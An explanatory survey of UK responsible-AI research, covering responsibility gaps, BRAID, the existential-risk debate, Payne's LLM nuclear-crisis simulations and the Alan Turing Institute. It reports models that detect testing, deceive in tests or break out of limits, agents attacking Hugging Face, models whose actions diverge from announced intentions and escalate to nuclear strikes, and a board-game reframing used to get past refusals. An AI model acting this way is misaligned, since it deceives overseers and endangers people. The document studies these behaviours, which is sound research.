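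According to RAi UK's white paper, engineers have made progress in assessing conventional machine learning by stating an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system should work safely, such as a motorway in daylight. A general-purpose model has no such domain and no single task for AMLAS to assess, so the methods TAS developed for drones and vehicles don't easily apply to it.

The best argument for covering so many topics is that AI often does harm through a particular use. Researchers who study a face-recognition model in isolation can measure its error rate, but they won't see the word "matched" in a police file. Researchers working only in a laboratory also won't know which sentence a judge needs in a summary. They have to work with police officers, lawyers and patients to find such problems, which requires many projects in different places. This argument partly justifies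 the spread of topics, but it doesn't justify studies too small to answer their own questions.

The reply is weaker where the danger comes from the model itself. In its white paper, RAi UK acknowledges the problem of models that detect when they are being tested. Such models could produce misleading results in a nurse's audit as easily as in a safety case. Auditors in hospitals, courts and police stations would all need the same research on how models behave when nobody is testing them, but a consortium that divides its work by profession has no obvious place for it.

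## Responsibility and AI ethics at Edinburgh

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person seems answerable, because nobody foresaw the harm or controlled the machine. For example, an audit may show that a hospital's AI assistant ranked a dying patient too low, but his family will also want somebody to answer for it. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, philosophers at the University of Edinburgh, think this description of the gap misses the main problem. Vallor directs the university's Centre for Technomoral Futures, co-directs a national research programme called BRAID, and is a prominent critic of the way many AI researchers talk about existential risk.

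### The argument for a gap

If a mechanical loom injures a worker, the blame usually falls on whoever failed to predict the danger or failed to prevent it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn are different. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
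2. A system that learns from data will sometimes cause harm that neither its makers nor its users could have foreseen or prevented, even when it works as designed.
3. Neither the makers nor the users are therefore responsible for that harm.
4. The system is not responsible either, because it is an unconscious machine.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Vallor and Vierkant discuss several replies in *Find the Gap* (2024). The most obvious is that the hospital knew it was buying an unpredictable system and could have refused. But suppose nurses working alone would make five fatal misjudgements a year, and nurses with the assistant only two. Without the assistant, three more patients would die each year, so it is hard to blame the hospital for buying it, yet the families of the two who still die would have nobody to answer for the deaths. The law can make a company pay, but Vallor and Vierkant doubt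 that a fine would satisfy the victims if, say, a driverless car drove through a homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam.

Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, denies that there is a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises him as arguing that if we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible, and if we cannot, it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible. But some families would then have to treat a death as they would a lightning strike, even though a company built the system and a hospital paid for it.

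### Vulnerability and answerability

Vallor and Vierkant reject the first premise. Experiments suggest that hunger, tiredness and hidden stereotypes influence people's choices without their noticing, and that people often invent reasons when asked for them. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that some of these findings may not replicate. But they argue that if responsibility required full knowledge and control of one's actions, hardly anyone would ever be responsible for anything, so they call knowledge and control a "red herring".

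The comparison is inexact because the experiments mostly concern whether people know why they act, whereas Matthias was concerned with whether they could foresee the result. For example, a driver may not know why he sped up but still know that speeding is dangerous.

Their alternative draws on Peter Strawson, Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who start from how people hold one another responsible in practice. On this view, being responsible is a skill rather than a fixed trait, and people maintain it through others' reactions. Blame is therefore partly a way of improving future conduct. For example, a patient's anger may lead a doctor to check her next diagnosis with a colleague, even if she could not have foreseen her original mistake.

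People can also be answerable for things that are not their fault. If you borrow a friend's car and a passing driver hits it while it is parked, you have done nothing wrong, but you still owe your friend an account of what happened and perhaps some help with the police report. In other cases the right response might be an apology, compensation or a change of practice.

For any of this to work, both sides must be vulnerable. The doctor's decision can hurt the patient, and the patient's reaction can hurt the doctor, through shame or the loss of her reputation. Software feels nothing, and the people behind it are usually too numerous and too distant for the patient's reaction to reach them. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap, and compare three cases:

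- A doctor misses a disease and cannot explain why. The patient knows who has to answer for it.
- A patient uploads test results and an AI system gives the wrong diagnosis. A medical professional checks samples of the system's output, in a team with engineers and data scientists. None of them has met the patient, and it is unclear which of them should answer.
- The same system makes the same mistake, but one doctor invented, built and deployed it alone. She may not know why it failed, yet she is clearly the person who must answer.

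The last case is meant to show that the difficulty comes from the number of people involved, not from ignorance or lack of control. It succeeds for ignorance but is less convincing about control, because the lone inventor can retrain or withdraw her system, and perhaps no single member of the team can. She also chose to deploy it, so saying that the deployer is responsible explains the case equally well.

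Another of their examples suggests that control does matter. An airline desk agent can see that a stranded passenger's flight is cancelled but cannot rebook the passenger or ring anyone who can. The agent is exposed to the passenger's anger, but both know that the anger is pointless. A hospital would therefore not close the gap by appointing a doctor to meet bereaved families unless that doctor could also investigate the ranking and suspend the assistant, because someone has to be able to prevent further mistakes even if nobody controlled the earlier one.

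Companies and bureaucracies created vulnerability gaps long before AI. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the whole problem reduces to older ones about collective action and dividing work among many people. Vallor and Vierkant agree that the gap is not new, but they think AI makes it worse by breaking up decisions that one person used to make from start to finish. They admit that their solution is incomplete. Their doctoral student Harry Weir-McAndrew is continuing the work until about August 2028, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap*.

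### The Centre for Technomoral Futures and *The AI Mirror*

The Centre for Technomoral Futures opened in 2020 as part of the Edinburgh Futures Institute, with a gift from Baillie Gifford and an initial commitment of ten years. "Technomoral" refers to the combination of technical and moral knowledge, which the centre regards as inseparable. Every technology involves judgements about what is worth doing. For example, an assistant that ranks patients by their chance of survival reflects different values from one that ranks them by pain. Morality in turn depends on techniques, since a hospital that wants to treat patients equally needs rotas, interpreters and a complaints procedure. The centre's projects have examined who controls farm data and how algorithms that allocate health care affect citizens' agency.

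Vallor's book *The AI Mirror* (2024) is mostly about AI systems that learn statistically from data and then produce more data of the same kind, such as text or images, as Hudson (2025) explains in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*. In *How AI prevents progress* (2024), an interview with New Humanist, Vallor compares the training data to light and the algorithm to the surface of a mirror, which determines how the light is reflected. She thinks a language model can produce an argument without reasoning, just as a mirror can show a face without being alive.

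One of her examples comes from the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. When researchers asked only how to take a goat across, models suggested pointless trips back and forth. Edinburgh's informatics researchers saw similar mistakes in 2025, when models mistook a question about counting rooms for the birthday paradox. These mistakes show that familiar patterns can mislead models, but they are weak evidence that models never reason, because trick questions catch people too. The mirror is also a poor comparison for systems that learn by trial and error, as AlphaGo did when it played against itself. Developers now train language models partly by trial and error too.

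The practical warning in Vallor's *The AI Mirror* does not depend on the mirror metaphor. Lee (2025), reviewing the book in *Critical Inquiry*, sees the danger in mistaking projections of the past for an account of what people could become. An AI assistant trained on a hospital's old records, for example, might learn from nurses' past decisions to give low priority to patients who play down their pain, and keep doing so after the nurses have learned better. Graeff (2025), in *The AI Mirror Book Review*, considers the main threat to be that people will leave morally difficult decisions to AI and so lose the ability to make them. As a remedy, Vallor proposes that people cultivate what she calls technomoral virtue, an idea from her 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues*.

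More capable AI would increase this danger, since nurses have more reason to follow a list that is nearly always right. Researchers could test the prediction by giving old cases to nurses who had used the assistant for years and to similar nurses who had never used it, then comparing their rankings. This would mainly measure clinical skill, however, and a decline in moral judgement is much harder to measure.

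### BRAID

Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) brings research from the arts and humanities into the development and use of AI. Vallor directs the programme with Ewa Luger, who holds a chair in human-data interaction at Edinburgh, in partnership with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI. AHRC launched it in 2022 and planned to spend £15.9 million on it by 2028, according to UKRI's *Responsible AI projects to boost creative and environment sectors*. UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)*, updated in October 2026, gives a later end date of May 2029.

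| Type of award | Number | Total | Average | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping projects, from February 2024 | 10 | £2.2 million | £220,000 | 6 months |
| Fellowships announced in May 2024 | 17 | £2.4 million | £141,000 | 12 or 18 months |
| Demonstrators, from January 2025 | 3 | £3.5 million | £1.17 million | 3 years |

These awards add up to £8.1 million, about half the budget. BRAID has since increased its fellowships to 25 and supported seven joint projects by British and American researchers. It also commissioned seven artworks about AI, which went on show during the Edinburgh festivals in August 2025.

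Each fellow works with an organisation outside academia. Edinburgh Innovations' *Partnerships to build collaborative and creative AI futures* (2024) lists Adobe, Microsoft, Arts Council England and the Royal Botanic Gardens at Kew among the partners. Some partners set the research questions. In the 2023 call for applicants, as described by the University of Edinburgh, the Scottish Parliament asked how to help its members respond to problems with AI, and Microsoft Research asked how to create "joyful and empowering experiences" with it. Microsoft's question could lead to good research, but a fellow answering it would have little scope to conclude that a product should not exist.

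One scoping project, run from Edinburgh, concerned generative AI in secondary schools. According to DDI's *The University of Edinburgh Takes the Lead in Responsible AI Integration*, the researchers planned to work out with young people what generative AI could look like there, on the principle that pupils have a right to be consulted. UKRI credits the ten scoping projects as a group with early-stage research and recommendations. That is a reasonable result for six months, but it does not show that any school changed its practices.

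One of the larger demonstrators is a project on equitable futures for live music, according to Goldsmiths' *Computing researchers partners on responsible AI demonstrator projects*. UKRI requires each demonstrator to make a practical change in a particular setting, so this one should eventually show whether musicians or venues were better off, but it is due to run until about the end of 2027. Only part of BRAID is safety research. Its work on policing could help prevent serious harm, while its fellowships on copyright and novel-writing are more about fairness and people's livelihoods.

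### The dispute over existential risk

An existential risk is one that could lead to human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In *The AI Mirror*, Vallor writes that executives and politicians who warn of such risks from powerful new AI "profoundly misunderstand the risk AI poses to humanity" (quoted in Comment's *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves*). She is concerned instead that people could lose confidence in their own judgement and the willingness to use it.

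Vallor objects partly to the word "superhuman". *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* describes how she challenged the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio about it at a conference in September 2023. Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. Vallor replies that "superhuman" means human but more so, and that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for running faster than we do. She argues that using the word for a machine that cannot love, suffer or hope implies that people are only machines for completing tasks. Bengio asked why a silicon machine could not perform any computation that a brain does.

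Both could be right, because they were discussing different things. A machine might perform every useful computation without having anything that Vallor values in a human life, but how dangerous it is depends on what it can do. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, people could try to stop them without first deciding whether they were conscious. Vallor accepts that unpredictable AI is dangerous in defence systems and critical infrastructure, and that governments urgently need to control it. Her argument is therefore an objection to a way of talking about AI more than to research on controlling it.

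In *A shrinking path to safety*, a post for the Edinburgh Futures Institute, Vallor and Luger (2023) criticised the UK government's plan to prepare for advanced AI mainly by hiring technical experts. They agreed that the government needed technical expertise but did not think it was enough. Car engineers once designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died at higher rates as a result. During the Covid pandemic, pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients. Vallor and Luger also asked whose values the government meant when it said AI should remain aligned with "our values and intentions".

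Researchers who worry about loss of control can accept all this and still say a technical problem remains. Even if doctors, patients and philosophers agreed on exactly how the hospital assistant should rank people, engineers would still have to make it follow that ranking, including when it could tell that nobody was checking. In July 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, wrote that no method existed for steering a potentially superintelligent system. They also expected training based on human feedback to fail once models outpaced the people judging them, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that people are deliberately trying to build something cleverer than themselves for the first time. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* adds that his fear of extinction is not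 a consensus view.

The case for separate technical work does not depend on the fear that AI will cause human extinction. Models have since deceived people in tests and broken out of their limits, and consulting a wider public about values would not by itself have prevented either. These incidents are much stronger evidence that technical work is needed than that AI will cause extinction.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a former fellow of the Edinburgh centre who is now at Carnegie Mellon University, tries to connect the two sides. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, where a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risk, where many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and mass unemployment have destroyed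 trust. An AI-driven cyber-attack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe official information, and governments cannot cooperate well enough to restore order.

A calculation shows how small harms could combine. Suppose a country can survive a long blackout unless at least three of five supports fail: emergency services, banks, communications, reliable news and public order. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that three or more fail is about 0.9%. If AI gradually raises each chance to 30%, the combined risk rises to about 16%. Tripling each support's chance of failure therefore makes collapse 19 times as likely, and a regulator responsible only for banks would miss most of that increase.

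The weakest step in Kasirzadeh's argument is from collapse to permanent collapse. She considers the objection that past civilisations fell without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid demonstrated. Covid showed how quickly a crisis can spread, but societies recovered from it. Her scenario also needs an attack on three continents at once, which is not a small harm. Preventing that attack would require much of the same technical work as preventing a decisive catastrophe.

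Kasirzadeh wants equal attention to both kinds of risk. She proposes central international control of the most advanced AI, along with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find. This is more useful than arguing over which danger is the real one, but the monitoring bodies would need to know when accumulated harm was approaching a breaking point. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that nobody yet has a good method for identifying one.

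## Military AI and nuclear strategy at King's College London

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy in the Defence Studies Department at King's College London, runs experiments in which language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Scholars of strategy worry about AI mainly because of escalation, in which each side retaliates more severely until both are in a war neither wanted. Leaders can sometimes stop this if they have time to find out that a radar was faulty or that a commander acted without orders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites James Johnson's argument that AI could undermine deterrence by shortening the time for decisions and obscuring the reasoning behind them. If one state's software recommends a response within a minute, rival states have a reason to make their own decisions faster.

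### Human control on paper and in practice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises concern who gives the order, but a person can give an order with little control over the decision. Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer must approve or reject each one. If checking a target properly takes ten minutes, the officer can check six and must decide on the other 54 without a proper check. To control the decision, a person needs enough time, independent information and the freedom to refuse.

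Human control over nuclear weapons could weaken in less visible ways. A president with sole power to launch may choose from three options that a language model helped to draft, without knowing that it left out a fourth. Jensen and colleagues, at the American think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, test models because they can influence advice in this way. States may even have an incentive to reduce human control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less power to call it off.

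People also need the skills to supervise a machine, since an officer who doesn't understand a system's weaknesses has little control over it. Caitlin Bentley of King's has a grant to study how workers can learn to build safe cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Her partners are the companies Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The project is about workforce training in general, not specifically military training.

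### Twenty-one simulated crises

Payne used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and Beta had 347, but Beta had stronger conventional forces.

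Each turn had three phases. A model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, predicted the opponent's next move, then announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides acted at the same time and saw each other's choices only afterwards. They chose from 30 options, each with a value that Payne hid from the models.

| Kind of action | Options | Values | Examples |
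|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | 8 | −95 to −5 | Surrender, withdrawal, ceasefire proposal |
| Return to starting positions | 1 | 0 | All forces go back |
| Non-nuclear escalation | 11 | 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| First nuclear steps | 5 | 125 to 450 | Nuclear alert, test explosion, one tactical strike (450) |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes (725), threat to cities (850), final warning (950) |
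| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Attack on the capital and population centres |

To imitate the confusion of war, the program gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced with one up to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was changed was told about the accident. Payne's models had accidents in 18 of the 21 games. None told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited them to consider doing so.

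At least one side crossed the tactical threshold of 450 in 95% of the games, and at least one reached 850 in 76%. Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose a concession, even when losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to threats in its headline, but quotes Payne applying it to tactical use. His paper reports 95% for both, with the signalling figure covering games in which both sides made nuclear signals. But the tactical-use count includes every option from 450 upwards, including those at 850 and 950, which are threats. Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before any nuclear strike, so the share of games with an actual strike could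 be as low as 17 in 21, or 81%, which would still be very high. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the study had not been peer reviewed.

Full nuclear war occurred three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing escalation levels of 950 in one game and 725 in the other.

### Deception and deadlines

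Payne treats a gap between what a model announced and what it did as a sign of deception. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. When its actions fell between 200 and 500 on the escalation scale, they went further than it had announced 70% of the time. In one game it announced a step worth 175 but threatened the enemy's cities instead. Its private reasoning was that it was losing territory and could not risk looking weak. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it was unpredictable at every level. GPT-5.2's actions matched about 75% of the time, and otherwise it tended to do less than it had announced.

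One of Payne's main examples of deception is doubtful. On turn 19 of a game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 announced and chose tactical strikes, rated 725, but an accident turned them into full nuclear war, rated 1,000. Payne lists the model's action as 1,000 and presents it as a surprise attack by a model that had built a reputation for restraint. If other gaps between announced and recorded actions also include accidents, the deception rates are too high, although Claude's private explanations show that some of its gaps were deliberate.

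GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. In nine of the games, the only limit given to the models was that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other 12, the scenario set a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, and the median of its highest escalation levels was 175. With one, it won six of eight games and the median was 900. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2's results, the chance that all six of its wins would fall in the deadline games is about 3%.

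This is fairly good evidence that something about those games changed its behaviour, but it may not have been the deadline. In one deadline scenario, leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that all options must be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the deadlines from the stories around them. He mentions earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario in which GPT-5.2 held back when nothing enforced the deadline. Those rounds would be the right comparison, but his list of open-ended games doesn't include that scenario. A cleaner experiment would run every scenario both with and without a deadline.

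### Rules that reward escalation

A more basic reason for caution is that the scoring penalised concessions. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher-valued option gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two values, and a lead of five points won the game. Suppose an opponent makes a nuclear signal worth 125. Returning to the starting positions, worth 0, leaves a gap of 125, while proposing a ceasefire, worth −15, leaves a gap of 140. A concession therefore left a side with less territory than returning to the starting positions, whatever the opponent did. The models could not see the values, but they could see the territory shift, and GPT-5.2 called it "the only victory metric".

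An attack on the enemy's capital could also win the game outright, and the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn. Nuclear combat destroyed each side's forces, but the winner lost nothing by killing civilians. The lack of concessions is therefore weak evidence that models cannot back down. Payne could test this by counting destroyed cities as a defeat for both sides, or by asking people to play under the same rules. His tournament had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been more restrained.

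The role-play prompts also make the results harder to interpret. Payne nicknames Gemini "The Madman", partly because its responses mentioned using its reputation for unpredictability. But the prompts described Beta's leader as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, so some of these remarks may repeat the briefing. Payne answers that a recognisable Cold War setting lets models draw on relevant knowledge. He adds that every model played both leaders and kept its own style, and that models with the same briefing would have played alike if the setting had dictated their choices. This is a good reply to the claim that the prompts determined everything, but it does not answer the objection about scoring, because the same rules rewarded escalation in every game.

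Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may treat it as a puzzle to solve. Payne suggests that human restraint depends partly on fear, which models do not feel. He also suggests that the taboo against nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks, since people have had only 80 years to test it and no crisis between great powers has ended in nuclear use. His experiment cannot show which of these explanations is right.

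### Two independent experiments

Two studies from August 2026 tested related behaviour using different methods from Payne's tournament. All three included GPT-5.2, which makes a comparison possible.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a game in which a model advises a nuclear-armed state on a single move against a state that cannot retaliate. Launching guarantees victory, and the prompt says the leadership expects to win. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs, even when its side was certain to win without a strike.

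Small changes in the prompt had large effects on some models. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write all analysis in English raised the rate to 93%. Adding an instruction to reason in Japanese instead gave a rate of 37%.

Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. They asked eight models to recommend what to do in 151 scenarios, which were written by specialists in international relations and had no score to win. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, and no model recommended a strike in more than 1.9%. GPT-5.2, which launched almost every time in a game that rewarded launching, recommended a strike at most about one time in 50 when advising a state in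 a realistic scenario.

Part of the contrast with Payne arises because he counts by game rather than by move. His games averaged about 31 moves across both players. If each move had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include at least one. That is still less than half of the 95% of games he reports, so the scoring, the long rivalry between the players or the models themselves must account for the rest.

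Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He expects them to influence such decisions indirectly, by selecting targets, assessing escalation or helping with communication during a crisis. For this use, inconsistent advice may matter as much as aggressive advice. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. An officer who asks once could act on a recommendation that the model would change if asked again. King's College London also concludes from the deadline games that testing a model in a single scenario may be insufficient. A defence ministry could apply both findings by repeating each test with different deadlines and wording before it buys a model.

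### The prisoner's dilemma

Payne had already studied how the prospect of future encounters affects models. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered them in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
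| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in the Edinburgh pricing game, defecting is always better in a single round, but the threat of punishment can make cooperation pay in the long run. Here the game ends after each round with probability *p*, so it lasts 1/*p* rounds on average. Suppose your opponent uses the rival shop's strategy, called grim trigger, and cooperates until you defect, then defects for ever. If you always cooperate, you can expect 3/*p* points. If you always defect, you get 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 4 + 1/*p* in total. Cooperation is at least as good when

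3/*p* ≥ 4 + 1/*p*, which means *p* ≤ 1/2.

A more forgiving opponent is easier to exploit. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies your last move, so you could alternate between defecting and cooperating to collect 5 points every other round. Steady cooperation is best against it only if *p* is at most 1/3.

Payne and Alloui-Cros set *p* at 10%, 25% or 75%. They ran seven tournaments with older and newer models, mostly against ten classic strategies such as these. The table shows the expected scores against grim trigger, calculated without the tournament's limit of 30 rounds, alongside how often the two newer models cooperated across all opponents.

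| Chance of ending | Score if you always cooperate | Score if you always defect | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini adapted to the shorter matches, but GPT-4o mini did not. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies with higher scores gained copies in the next phase. At 75%, Gemini grew from two of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. Gemini averaged 2.21 points per move and GPT-4o mini 2.17, so the selection rule turned a small difference in scores into a large difference in player numbers. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

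They argue that the models reasoned about the game rather than just recalling the literature on it. In a sample of Gemini's explanations at 75%, almost all mentioned how soon the game might end. This fits their view, but as the Imperial and UCL experiments on faithfulness showed, a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. Changing the payoffs would be a better test. If mutual cooperation earned 4.5 points instead of 3, cooperating against grim trigger would be worth 6 points at 75%, compared with 5.3 for defecting. A model that understood the incentives should then cooperate more, while one that had merely learned to defect in short games would not.

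Payne sees striking parallels between the models' styles in the tournaments and in the nuclear crises. Gemini was the most ruthless model in the tournaments and the most erratic in the crises. But Claude was the most forgiving model in 2025 and a "calculating hawk" in 2026, and OpenAI's models went from ignoring that a game might end soon to reacting sharply to deadlines. The companies had released newer models in between, and the games were very different. A ministry should therefore not assume that a developer's next model will behave like its last one.

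### Cooperation in larger groups

Yali Du's project at King's, "Evaluating the Cooperative Behaviour of Systems of Generative Agents", is a technical counterpart to Payne's work. The UK AI Security Institute funded it through the same scheme as Edinburgh's project on agents in games.

Systems of many agents raise problems that two-player games leave out. Suppose four agents have 10 units each and can contribute to a common fund, which doubles the contributions and shares the total equally. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 20. If one keeps its 10 units while the others contribute, it ends up with 25 and the others with 15. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish a defector by defecting in return. With the common fund, an agent that stops contributing to punish the defector also hurts the two that are still cooperating, and they may stop too. Agents that cooperate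 well in pairs could therefore do badly as a group.

An evaluation would also have to measure how cooperation affects people outside the group, because counting how often agents cooperate would not show who benefits. Four agents that managed a shared radio channel fairly would serve their users well, while agents that kept prices high, as in the pricing game, would be cooperating just as successfully at customers' expense.

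## The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It opened in 2015, is based at the British Library in London, and brings together academics from many universities to work on subjects ranging from air traffic control to online disinformation. Since 2025 the government has pressed it to focus on defence and national security, which leaves less capacity for its research on ethics and public policy.

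### Research that needs more than one university

Some problems need more people, data and contacts than one university has. During the Covid pandemic, the Turing and the Royal Statistical Society set up a joint laboratory that recruited experts from across the country to answer the government's questions. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), by an independent panel under Nick Jennings, cites the laboratory as an example of work that standard research grants could not easily have supported. Another example is the Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), where policy makers work with researchers from many disciplines.

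The panel thought a national institute should bring together the country's best experts, stay independent of companies and other interests, represent the UK abroad, and have a clearly defined role in relation to government. It didn't settle what that role should be, and left ministers and funders to say whether they wanted the Turing to be their main adviser on AI.

In the 2014 Budget, the Chancellor, George Osborne, announced £42 million over five years for a data science institute named after Alan Turing. Its goals were vague from the start, according to *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), an essay based on interviews with insiders, academics and civil servants. Its remit expanded to include AI two years after it opened, according to Claridge's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (2025). The founding universities were Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL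 and Warwick, and by 2024 more than a dozen universities backed it, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024).

UKRI hoped the Turing's success would benefit everyone else. Its *Transforming Our World With AI* (2021) set out a plan for a connected national research community, convened by a central organisation that would build on the institute. But some of the academics whom Jennings's panel interviewed saw the Turing as a competitor. Others complained that they had too few chances to work with it, or that a single university could have run some of its programmes, although the panel also heard the opposite view. The founding universities had shaped the Turing's governance, and the panel wanted a broader board on which no member had a veto. Jean Innes, then the institute's chief executive, replied that the Turing had since rewritten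 its constitution to meet this demand.

### Ethics guidance and security research

In 2019 David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute wrote a guide to AI ethics and safety for the public sector, which the government published as official guidance. It recommends that AI systems be fair, accountable, sustainable and transparent, and it treats accuracy, reliability, security and robustness as part of sustainability. A hospital that followed it would have to check how often its triage assistant misranked patients and whether it misranked some groups more often than others. The institute's *Turing 2.0 Institute Strategy* (2023) similarly described bias and misuse as problems to solve before releasing a technology. Jennings's panel also praised the institute's research on verifying fairness in AI models and noted that it hosts the UK's AI Standards Hub.

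Three researchers at CETaS, which works on national security, won a grant from the AI Security Institute to study AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents and how to reduce the risk of public disorder. They were Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell. The Turing was also a partner in the grant programme, and its director of public policy, Helen Margetts, welcomed the launch in the government's announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. This overlap illustrates why Jennings's panel wanted a clear register of interests, though it doesn't mean that the Turing helped to choose its own project.

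In February 2026 CETaS published a report on the same subject, probably as a result of that grant. It found that AI-enabled information threats had accompanied at least 15 major crises around the world between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. Some people used deepfakes to spread conspiracy theories or encourage violence. Chatbots were also a concern, because if someone asks about a bombing an hour after it happened, a chatbot may confidently name a culprit based on rumours when there are no reliable reports yet.

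Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that CETaS wants the government to adopt a crisis response strategy specifically for AI, with protocols for what officials should do when people use AI to mislead the public. Its researchers argue that existing arrangements cannot cope with the speed and scale of the problem. If 1,000 people have seen a fake video and its audience doubles every 20 minutes, for example, 8,000 will have seen it after an hour and 512,000 after three. A correct official statement that takes three hours to approve would come too late for most of them, but a hasty one could be wrong because the police may not yet know what happened.

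The 15 crises show that the problem is widespread, but not how much damage AI did. People spread false rumours after attacks long before deepfakes existed, and some who shared a fake video might have joined a riot anyway. Researchers could better estimate AI's effect by comparing how far AI-generated and ordinary false claims about a single incident spread, and how many people believed each.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence and Security Grand Challenge AI Security Call for Proposals 2024* (2024) also invited outside bids for projects on protecting AI systems.

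### From three challenges to one mission

Defence was already one of the three "grand challenges" in the Turing's 2023 strategy, alongside health and the environment. UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* says a programme to ensure that the UK had "a fair digital society" would accompany the three challenges. Jennings's panel supported the strategy but found that it lacked detail. It recommended at least £15 million a year in core funding, which pays for things such as rent, administration and some research, on condition that the Turing reformed its governance and produced proper business and financial plans. In 2024 the Chancellor announced £100 million. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* describes this as a five-year package, so it comes to £20 million a year.

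Ninety-three employees signed a letter of no confidence in the institute's leaders in late 2024. The leaders were planning to cut its portfolio from 104 projects to 22. Bug's *Turingov institut za AI morao bi se baviti obrambenim pitanjima, smatraju vladajući*, a Croatian article that draws partly on BBC reporting, gives these figures.

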